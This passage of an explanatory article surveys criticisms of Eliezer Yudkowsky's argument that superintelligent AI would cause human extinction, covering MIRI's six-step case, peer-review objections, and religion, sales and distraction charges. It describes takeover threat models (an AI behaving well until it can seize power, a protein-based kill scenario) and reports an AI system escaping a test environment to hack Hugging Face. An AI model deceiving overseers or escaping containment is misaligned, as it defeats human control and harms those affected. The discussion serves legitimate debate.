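# Criticisms of Eliezer Yudkowsky's rhetoric on AI extinction, and the replies

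## Who Yudkowsky is, what he argues and where he published it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who argues that an AI more capable than people, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone on Earth. He has argued this for about two decades, mostly on blogs and web forums, and more recently in a magazine article and a bestselling book. Critics object that independent experts have not vetted his case, that it resembles older stories about the end of the world, and that he states it more confidently than he can justify. His defenders reply that people who believe this should say so plainly.

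Yudkowsky, born in 1979, grew up in a Modern Orthodox Jewish household in Chicago. He left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself, without attending high school or college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose mission, according to the scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, was to build safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. He first wanted to build a superhuman mind himself but, according to Transformer's *Book Review*, turned to safety after realising that such a system could be very hard to control.

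His warnings also drew people towards AI. Greg Brockman, later a co-founder of OpenAI, read him avidly, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major backer, the investor Peter Thiel. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, was an early follower of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which Yudkowsky helped to start. Rationalists try to reason more accurately by studying probability and common errors of judgement. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and have funded much work on AI risk.

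The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history it did technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. Soares co-wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, he did about half the work of making Yudkowsky's polarising and very wordy style readable for a popular audience.

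Yudkowsky's other institution is LessWrong, a public forum he founded in February 2009. Since 2006 he had been writing for Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong members post essays and comment and vote on each other's. Much of the argument about AI and extinction first appeared on LessWrong.

### The argument in six steps

In this debate, "superintelligence" means an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. No such system exists yet, and the argument concerns what would happen if someone built one. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, explains the argument at length. The argument can be summarized in six steps.

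1. AI will surpass humans. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went in three days from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any person. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI that can do AI research could also improve itself, and each improvement would speed up the next.

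2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. Long and difficult projects need a system that keeps heading for its target and finds a way round whatever blocks it. The chess program Stockfish does this on the board, with no need for feelings or desires in the human sense. Companies are trying to build systems that do it in the wider world, because such systems would be useful. To a system of this sort, people who try to switch it off or change its goal are an obstacle like any other.

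3. Training will not give it the aims its makers intend. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They run an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the system's aims off the numbers. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, yet it produced people who crave sweet and fatty food and who went on to invent junk food. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a safe goal (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment). It regards both as unsolved and inner alignment as the more fundamental.

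4. Almost any other aims conflict with human survival. Whatever an AI is trying to do, more energy, matter and control will usually help. Humans use the same resources, and they could build a rival AI. Even a system that saw no threat in people might cover the planet with machinery whose waste heat made it uninhabitable. According to an old slogan that MIRI repeats, the AI need not hate anyone, since people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

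5. A superintelligence would win. As a minimum, MIRI asks the reader to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments take time, so that technology would not advance by the same factor, but expects such a nation to need fewer of them.

6. There is no second try. Engineers normally learn from failure. With AI they can fail safely only on systems too weak to take over, and a system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to behave well until it had the chance. The methods must therefore work the first time anyone relies on them against a system that could kill everybody. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it.

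MIRI concludes that extinction is the default outcome and that governments should halt work on superintelligence worldwide. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their conclusion to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and Yudkowsky does not think safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he supposes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build an aligned one in about six months. But nobody has that textbook, and he thinks people can't work out its contents in the usual way, by trial and error. His standard of success is low enough that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

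The conclusion depends on every step, so a reader who rejects one need not accept it. Reviewers of the book have criticized different steps. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts, among other things, that alignment is as hard as stated in step 3, while the reviewer in The Argument thinks the book barely defends step 2.

### The texts and their venues

Yudkowsky's best-known early writing is the Sequences, more than 300 blog posts on reasoning, philosophy and science. He wrote them for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and MIRI collected them as an ebook in 2015. LessWrong users still use their vocabulary, which is one reason outsiders can find the AI argument hard to follow.

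He addressed scholars more directly in 2008, when he contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. In it, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) brought together some 25 experts on dangers that included nuclear war, pandemics and AI. One of his chapters covers the mental biases that distort people's judgement of such dangers. The other, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, sets out his concerns about AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later discussed it in their standard university textbook on AI. His prose is wry and fairly relaxed. The 2006 draft of the chapter on biases opens with "All else being equal, not many people would prefer to destroy the world."

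Yudkowsky's tone had darkened by 2022. On 1 April he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". Kraus quotes the opening, where he calls it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The April Fools' Day date confused readers, and a MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title and the last answer were jokes and the rest was sincere.

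*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, summarises the post's practical advice as maximising the log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, so someone who thinks survival very unlikely still has a reason to work on small improvements. The reply accepts that aim, at least for the sake of argument, but objects to the slogan as depressing.

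Two months later, on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which remains the fullest forum statement of the case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for an AI with the range of human abilities.) He introduces it as a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and says that he had failed several times to write something better. The list mixes technical claims about training with complaints about other researchers. It also contains his best-known illustration of step 5, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture becomes the first stage of a factory for microscopic machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast of the method it would choose.

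The argument reached a much wider audience through TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and said states should be ready to enforce it by airstrike on a rogue data centre. TIME described him as a decision theorist, someone who studies how a rational agent should choose, and as widely regarded as a founder of his field.

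*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, followed on 16 September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. In the first part, they explain why they think superintelligence would be dangerous. In the middle chapters, they tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control and takes over the world, and in the last part they propose an international ban.

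| Text | Date | Venue | Editor before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | 2006–2009; ebook 2015 | Blogs; ebook from MIRI | No academic editor |
| Chapters on biases and on AI | 2008 | Oxford University Press volume | Academic editors (Bostrom and Ćirković) |
| "Death with Dignity" | 1 April 2022 | LessWrong | No academic editor |
| *AGI Ruin* | 5 June 2022 | LessWrong | No academic editor |
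| TIME article | 29 March 2023 | News magazine | Magazine editors |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 September 2025 | Little, Brown, a trade publisher | Publisher's editors |

Of these texts, only the two 2008 chapters went through an academic editor. Yudkowsky's other work of that kind includes *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), written for a Cambridge University Press handbook, and a few papers in conference and workshop proceedings, one of them with Soares. All of this work is more than ten years old and predates ChatGPT and similar systems. The texts from 2022 onward, which put the case most starkly, had no academic editor.

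### Peer review, preprints and p(doom)

Review by an academic editor is a weaker check than peer review. In peer review, a journal or press sends a manuscript to independent specialists, normally anonymous, who look for errors and can have it rejected or revised before publication. The editors of a collected volume may send chapters to such referees or only read them themselves. The website for *Global Catastrophic Risks* quotes *Nature*, which called the book a mine of "peer-reviewed information", but this does not show who refereed which chapter.

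A preprint is a research paper posted publicly before peer review, or without it. Preprints are routine in AI research, so the lack of a referee's approval is less unusual there than in medicine. Posts on a forum such as LessWrong are less formal still. Readers there do criticise posts, often at length, but only after publication, and they cannot require an author to make changes.

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It overlaps with the more formal term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Figures for p(doom) are hard to compare because people attach different conditions to them. MIRI's 90 per cent applies only if governments do not step in. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes,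 once gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and in 2024 put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent without giving a date. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus thinks premature. Estimates have also varied within MIRI. When a colleague surveyed its researchers in about 2021, only five replied, and they put the risk at between 66 and 98 per cent.

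### Three separate questions

Arguments about Yudkowsky often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether a superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, how much power a lead in intelligence brings, and what people do in the meantime. The answer does not depend on who makes the claim or where. The claim could be true even if it came from someone without a degree writing on a blog, and publication in a refereed journal would not guarantee that it was.

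Most readers cannot test the six steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for themselves. To decide whether they have good reason to believe it, they have to ask whether independent specialists have examined the reasoning, whether Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier forecasts came true, and how well the two have answered objections. A claim can be true without this kind of support. Kraus concludes that the thesis is unproven, but also that it is too early for sceptics to declare victory.

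A person can accept much of Yudkowsky's argument and still think it is unwisely worded, and that the book's title, the April Fool's post or the talk of airstrikes does harm. Transformer's reviewer comes close to this position, agreeing that AI companies must at some point stop but finding the book's prose smug and its policy proposals needlessly shocking. Judging the wording requires evidence about whether readers believe what they read and what they do about it.

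## The academic objection that the case has not been independently vetted

Many academics object to the extinction argument before considering any of its six steps, because of where Yudkowsky and his allies publish it. The philosopher David Thorstad made this objection in a June 2023 essay on how effective altruists evaluate research. He wrote that scholars see people growing more confident in unusual views, such as that AI may soon kill everyone, and notice that many of them have no academic credentials or publication record. Readers who cannot check an argument have to rely on someone who can, and in academia that is usually an anonymous referee. Thorstad complains that people who publish on blogs and forums expect similar trust without having passed a similar check.

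### Journal review and *AGI Ruin*

Thorstad's essay covers effective altruist writing in general and does not discuss Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin*, but the post is a good test of Thorstad's points.

Scholars normally submit their work to a journal or press with no stake in its conclusions. Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on a forum he had founded, where many readers had learned the subject from his earlier essays. Thorstad thinks that when a venue is devoted to one cause, outsiders can't easily tell whether its readers praise a piece because it is well reasoned or because they already agreed with it.

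Journal referees also read a manuscript before the public does. Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* without refereeing, and critics responded afterwards in comments and other posts. He could still have revised it, but many people would already have read the first version. Some forum writers show drafts to colleagues before posting. Thorstad approves, but points out that academics do this too and treat it as preparation for review.

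A journal editor usually picks at least two referees, most of whom have a doctorate and have published on the topic. *AGI Ruin* would have needed referees from several fields, because few people could assess all its claims about how training shapes neural networks, about natural selection, and about what an AI could build from custom-made proteins. Anyone with a LessWrong account could comment, and some who did knew a great deal about machine learning. But nobody was responsible for finding a biochemist, so only by chance would one read the passage on proteins.

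Referees are normally anonymous so that they can criticise senior people without fear. Anonymity seems to matter to them, since 47% of reviewers in Ware's (2008) survey of 3,040 academics, *Peer Review*, said they would be less willing to review if the author learned their name. LessWrong lets people write under pseudonyms, which gives them some of the same freedom. However, a journal's editor knows who the referee is and chose them for their knowledge, while someone reading a pseudonymous comment can judge only the comment itself. Commenters who use their real names and hope for a career in AI safety have a reason to be tactful towards one of the field's founders.

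Finally, an editor can refuse to publish a paper, or require its author to address the referees' points first. Editors in Ware's survey said they rejected about half of all submissions, 20% before review and 30% after it. Nobody had that power over *AGI Ruin*. Readers could vote and comment on it, but Yudkowsky was free to ignore every comment.

Thorstad says that review without this power has little force, and he finds the same weakness in more formal arrangements. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, sometimes paid outside experts to review its reports before publication. The reports' authors tended to know who the reviewers were, and Thorstad had never heard of the foundation scrapping a report after bad reviews. In another of his examples, critics judged that research by Conjecture, an AI safety company, fell below the standard of a workshop paper, and they advised the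 company to set up internal peer review. Conjecture called their critique a hit piece and, according to Thorstad, declined to answer its main points in detail. An author who responded that way to a journal's referees would probably not get published.

### How well review works

*AGI Ruin* had no referees, which would hardly matter if referees could not tell good work from bad. Thorstad argues that they can, relying on two studies of citations and on Ware's survey.

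The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2008. A committee of scientists had given each application a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Li and Agha counted the articles that each grant produced within five years, the citations to those articles up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year. They also adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, career stage, past grants and institution, so that a committee that simply favoured famous names would not seem good at judging research.

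After these adjustments, a score one percentile point worse was associated with about 1.6% fewer citations. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer articles, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer articles among the most-cited 1% of their year. Lars Lefgren, an economist quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, called this good news because it suggests that grant reviewers "do on average have a clue".

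The pattern holds only on average. Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* that the data are noisy. The mean grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 15% is about 44 citations at the mean, so the score is a weak guide to how any single grant will turn out. Li and Agha also found no sign that the committees helped to screen out work that few people would cite, once the applicants' records were taken into account. This is a problem for Thorstad, who wants referees to keep out poor work as well as recognise good work.

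Grant review also differs from manuscript review because the committee judges a plan, with no finished results to check for mistakes. Thorstad treats this as a reason for optimism, since reviewers who can pick out good research from a proposal should do better with the completed paper. That is plausible for ranking papers, but it is not evidence that referees find errors or get authors to correct them.

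Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, provide more relevant evidence. They matched anonymised submissions to four leading economics journals with the citations the papers later received. Papers that referees recommended more strongly tended to get more citations, and editors followed the referees' advice closely. Publication in a leading journal may itself attract citations, but recommendations were still strong predictors in their model, which allowed for this effect and for systematic gaps between citations and quality.

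Both studies measure success by citations, which partly reflect quality, but people also cite work because it is famous or because they want to attack it. Referees and later citers also usually belong to the same field. If the whole field shares a mistake, its referees will approve papers that make the mistake and its researchers will cite them, so approval will still correlate with citations. AI safety researchers often refer to *AGI Ruin*, but academic critics would not accept that as proof that it is sound.

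Ware surveyed researchers about peer review. Of the respondents, 93% disagreed that it is unnecessary, 85% said that it greatly helps scientific communication, and 83% believed that without it there would be no control. About 90% said it had improved their last published paper, and 64% said it had found scientific errors in that paper. These are the opinions of people inside the system, since some 90% of the authors were also reviewers, and a consortium of publishers paid for the survey. Even so, 32% agreed that journal peer review needs a complete overhaul, nearly as many as the 35% who disagreed.

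Ware also reports evidence less favorable to peer review, which Thorstad leaves out. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found little empirical support for the claim that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, though Ware stresses that this doesn't show that peer review fails. In another study, editors at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found an average of two errors. None found more than five, and 16% found none. A study in clinical neuroscience found that two reviewers agreed about a paper only slightly more often than by chance. At that level of agreement, an editor would need six reviewers for a reliable verdict, but the editors in Ware's survey used an average of 2.3.

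The survey also asked about the kind of review that forums provide, where readers respond after publication. Among the researchers, 53% called it a useful supplement to formal review. Only 19% thought it could be an equally powerful alternative, while 57% rejected the idea. Most were guessing, since just 8% had experienced this kind of review as authors.

This evidence supports a weaker claim than Thorstad's "the system works". Referees rank research better than chance and often improve it, but they also miss many errors. None of these studies covered arguments about machines that do not yet exist. A referee can check the reasoning in such an argument and its use of other people's results, but has no experiment to inspect.

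### A community that checks its own work

Forum comments might be a fair substitute for peer review if the commenters were independent of the author and of one another. Sociological work on AI safety suggests that they often are not.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined how it produces and spreads ideas through online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads its books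 and forums, takes a job building language models because of that reading, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. They say real people follow much the same path and then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

This matters because agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a common source. Suppose a judge is twice as likely to endorse a sound argument as an unsound one. If four such judges independently endorse an argument, the odds that it is sound rise sixteenfold, but if three of them just follow the fourth, the odds only double. A newcomer who meets the extinction argument on a forum, in a forecast, in a research paper and in a prize-winning essay may think four independent judges have approved it.

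Much of the money also comes from the same place. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. The article also describes a field in which funders and researchers in the San Francisco area are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Such relationships also occur in small academic fields, and Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these conflicts of interest in good faith.

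Thorstad thinks prize money can also tilt a debate without anyone intending it, because funders naturally reward work that makes sense to them. In an earlier essay, he mentions $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI.

The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only once they have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that a professional job in alignment is not enough. This does screen authors, but by their standing with insiders. A journal editor looking for an independent referee would often want someone outside that circle.

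Outside checks are also scarce in the field's more formal research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

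In early 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a long anonymous critique of the movement. They complained that it builds on quick blog posts by prominent members who have little relevant expertise and neither consult specialists nor read their work. They said other people then cite the posts and put them on reading lists until they become accepted wisdom, even though the people who wrote them often don't think they should have that status. The critics named disaster risk reduction, futures studies, and science and technology studies as fields that had worked on similar problems for decades while effective altruists started from scratch.

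They also accused the movement of choosing its experts to suit its conclusions. They said effective altruists cite the standing of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, when he warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but ignore or attack climate scientists of similar rank who say the same of climate change. The critics doubted that a panel of AI researchers, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would endorse views as extreme as those of leading effective altruists.

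The critics stayed anonymous, so readers can't check their credentials, and they admit that part of their case rests on personal experience. The objection also fits some of Yudkowsky's work less well, such as his 2008 chapter on biases, which draws on decades of experimental psychology. But the critics add an explanation of why serious objections might not surface on a forum. They say the movement welcomes technical corrections but resists criticism of its basic assumptions or leading figures, and that people who depend on a few connected funders keep such criticism to themselves. Their best example is a contest that effective altruists ran for criticism of their own movement. One pseudonymous entry warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

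Academic computer science has trouble with independence too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. They make this argument in their introduction to the special issue of *First Monday* that includes the study by Ahmed and colleagues (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, a referee from that field would be independent of Yudkowsky but perhaps not of the companies he wants to stop.

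### What the objection implies about extinction

None of this is evidence that a superintelligence would spare anyone. To show that the conclusion is wrong, or merely unsupported, a critic has to find a flaw in one of the argument's steps, and Thorstad does not try to do that in his essay on peer review.

The objection weakens some common reasons for believing the conclusion. A reader who can't assess the steps of the argument may be impressed by Yudkowsky's certainty, or by how many intelligent people on LessWrong agree with him. Without outside review, his certainty shows only how the argument looks to him, and the people who agree with him largely learned the subject from the same texts. The same goes for the 90% estimate by MIRI's research leadership.

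Thorstad says that most scholars neither read nor respond to work of this kind because they think it is unlikely to be worth their time. If so, the lack of a detailed refutation in the journals is not evidence for or against the argument, because most specialists have not examined it. This has begun to change since he wrote. Transformer reports that safety research is gaining ground in computer science departments, which gives the argument more potential referees.

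Thorstad's essay has the same weakness, as he acknowledges, since he published it on a blog without review. He says an average post takes him perhaps four hours and an average paper four months, and he advises readers who want to understand peer review to read the academic literature instead. The studies he cites are in print, so anyone can compare them with his summary. Readers who doubt the central steps of *AGI Ruin* have less to check them against, because no experiment can yet show what a superintelligence would do.

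Yudkowsky's defenders give several reasons for avoiding journals, including how slow they are. But the anonymous critics would accept any process "genuinely equivalent" to peer review, provided that the expert reviewers come from outside the movement.

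## The objection that AI doom is an end-times story, a sales pitch or a distraction

Thorstad objects to where the extinction argument appears, while other critics object to the kind of story it is. Some see it as religious prophecy in technical language, some as an advertisement for AI, and some as a distraction from harm AI already does. These complaints grew louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Writers often make two or three of them in the same article, but each complaint needs different evidence. The religious comparison is about why people believe in the danger, the sales charge is about who gains from the warnings, and the distraction charge is about what everyone else neglects meanwhile.

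### The comparison with religion

The end-times comparison was first applied to AI's optimists. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books by Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and other enthusiasts follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those stories, a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one in which the faithful receive new, immortal bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec expected people to escape death by copying their minds into machines.

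Yudkowsky began as one of these enthusiasts. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) divides his thinking into three stages: youthful excitement about superhuman intelligence, a belief that it might be malign but that people could align it, and his present view that it will kill everyone. Watkins overstates the present view by saying that Yudkowsky rejects the possibility that AI could ever be aligned. All three stages involve the same godlike machine and differ only in its intentions.

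Watkins explains the appeal of such a machine using *The Sense of an Ending*, a study of fiction by the critic Frank Kermode. Kermode argued that people always live in the middle of history, and that stories about the end of the world give history a beginning, a middle and an end, like a life or a novel. Watkins adds that these stories make life feel meaningful, and he thinks Yudkowsky has a personal need for that. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged 19. In his eulogy, Yudkowsky refused all consolation and wrote that no sentient being deserves death, and he gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky was always really writing "about and against death" rather than about AI.

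In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) extends the end-times comparison to Yudkowsky's followers. The essay opens with Dürer's woodcut of the Four Horsemen and has sections with titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan argues that a community devoted to clear thinking produced salvation stories and abusive experiments, and that this history matters now that its former members want the public to trust them about AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse both grew out of seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL.

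The end-times comparison can be read as an argument about evidence. People in many periods have expected the world to end soon, and so far all of them have been wrong. If people are prone to such beliefs whether or not there is a danger, the beliefs are weak evidence of danger. Suppose a community would raise the alarm with 90% probability if a danger were real and 10% if it were not. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by nine. If a tendency to expect apocalypse raises the 10% to 60%, the alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

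Even on these invented figures, the alarm is still some evidence of danger, and never evidence against it. Like the lack of peer review, the objection weakens only testimony, not the steps of the argument that readers can check for themselves. Kermode's theory explains the appeal of any story about the end, so it can't be used to separate true warnings from false ones. People told apocalyptic stories about nuclear war too, and the bombs were real. Watkins more or less grants this when he writes that he can't say whether AI will one day kill everyone.

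The parallel is also looser for Yudkowsky's present view than for his early one. Believers in an apocalypse usually expect to be saved, but in Yudkowsky's story the people who saw it coming die with everyone else. His prediction is conditional, as the "If" in his book's title shows, and he wants governments to prevent the disaster, whereas most prophets of the end tell people to prepare for something they cannot stop. (Jonah, whose warning led Nineveh to repent, is an exception.) The explanation from grief also fits badly. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that superintelligence would help to defeat death, and he now campaigns for a worldwide ban on building it. Fear of death would better explain clinging to that hope than giving it up.

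### The sales charge

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, whether or not anyone means them to. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for trillion-dollar stock-market flotations. Companies worth that much, he argues, need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. An AI able to wipe out civilisation, he jokes, "can surely handle some work emails". He allows that the risks can be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

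Other people do see a corporate scheme, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, replies to them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He describes three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: making the product sound impressive, keeping newspapers off the subject of present harms, and, in the most popular version, getting rules so strict that only a few well-connected companies could satisfy them. He calls all of these stories clearly false.

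He argues that people outside the AI companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others left AI companies at some cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, now warn of catastrophe. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

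Alexander also shows that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was not working in technology in October 2013, when he joined Yudkowsky and others in a long discussion of AI risk strategy. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI and was saying in public that companies might neglect safety in a race to build the technology first.

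This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Serazio never denied that, and sincere warnings could still help sales. Showing that they do would take evidence that buyers or investors respond to talk of extinction, and there is little of it. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to be selling convenience in the advertising they pay for.

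It is harder to tell whether talk of existential risk attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis of the sceptics' case, found no evidence that such talk had increased investment. Funding for generative AI rose to nearly eight times its 2022 level within a year, reaching $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster progress then made people worry. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so sceptics may want independent confirmation.

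The charge that AI doom is a sales pitch fits AI executives better than it fits Yudkowsky. He has no AI to sell, and the worldwide ban he wants would end the companies' most ambitious research. It would also be useless to a company hoping for rules that keep out its rivals. He does have a book to sell, but he had published the same warning free online for many years before he wrote it.

Yudkowsky may still have helped the industry against his wishes, through his early influence on a founder of OpenAI and his help to DeepMind's founders. Watkins counts him among the main sources of the industry's ideas. This version of the sales-pitch objection is the hardest for him to answer, because it doesn't depend on his having a bad motive.

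The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. He says companies exploited old tales about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe the myth themselves. But Ball himself mentions earlier warnings, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk came out in 2008, two years before DeepMind began and seven before OpenAI. The companies may have amplified the story and profited from it, but they got it from people like Yudkowsky.

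Critics of AI safety have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that the warnings are a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation, and that these groups and insiders have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups also back the warnings and deserve scepticism. If money discredits a speaker, it discredits people in both camps, and it doesn't settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

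### The distraction charge

Gebru considers the extinction story a diversion and points out that some of the people telling it have invested heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues collect her remarks and similar ones. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. Thorstad likewise says that companies use existential risk to present themselves as safety-minded, which eases the pressure on them to address the harm they cause now.

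In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) adds fraud, AI-generated child pornography, violations of artists' copyright and political deepfakes, which he thinks need urgent legislation. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

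Ball also makes an argument about blame that would hold even if the risk of extinction were real. In July 2026 an OpenAI system got out of what should have been a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. News reports said that it had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the system a route to the internet. If she is right, people who describe the software as a villain are excusing a careless company. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a similar lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. He considers the real danger mundane, and thinks AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

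Mitchell's account explains how the system got out, but not why it then attacked another company against its makers' wishes, which is what worries alignment researchers. The same incident can be evidence of both poor security and aims that nobody intended, so it is hard to draw a sharp line between present and future harms.

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction charge as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

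- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives come to dominate policy debates, in which they argue for self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
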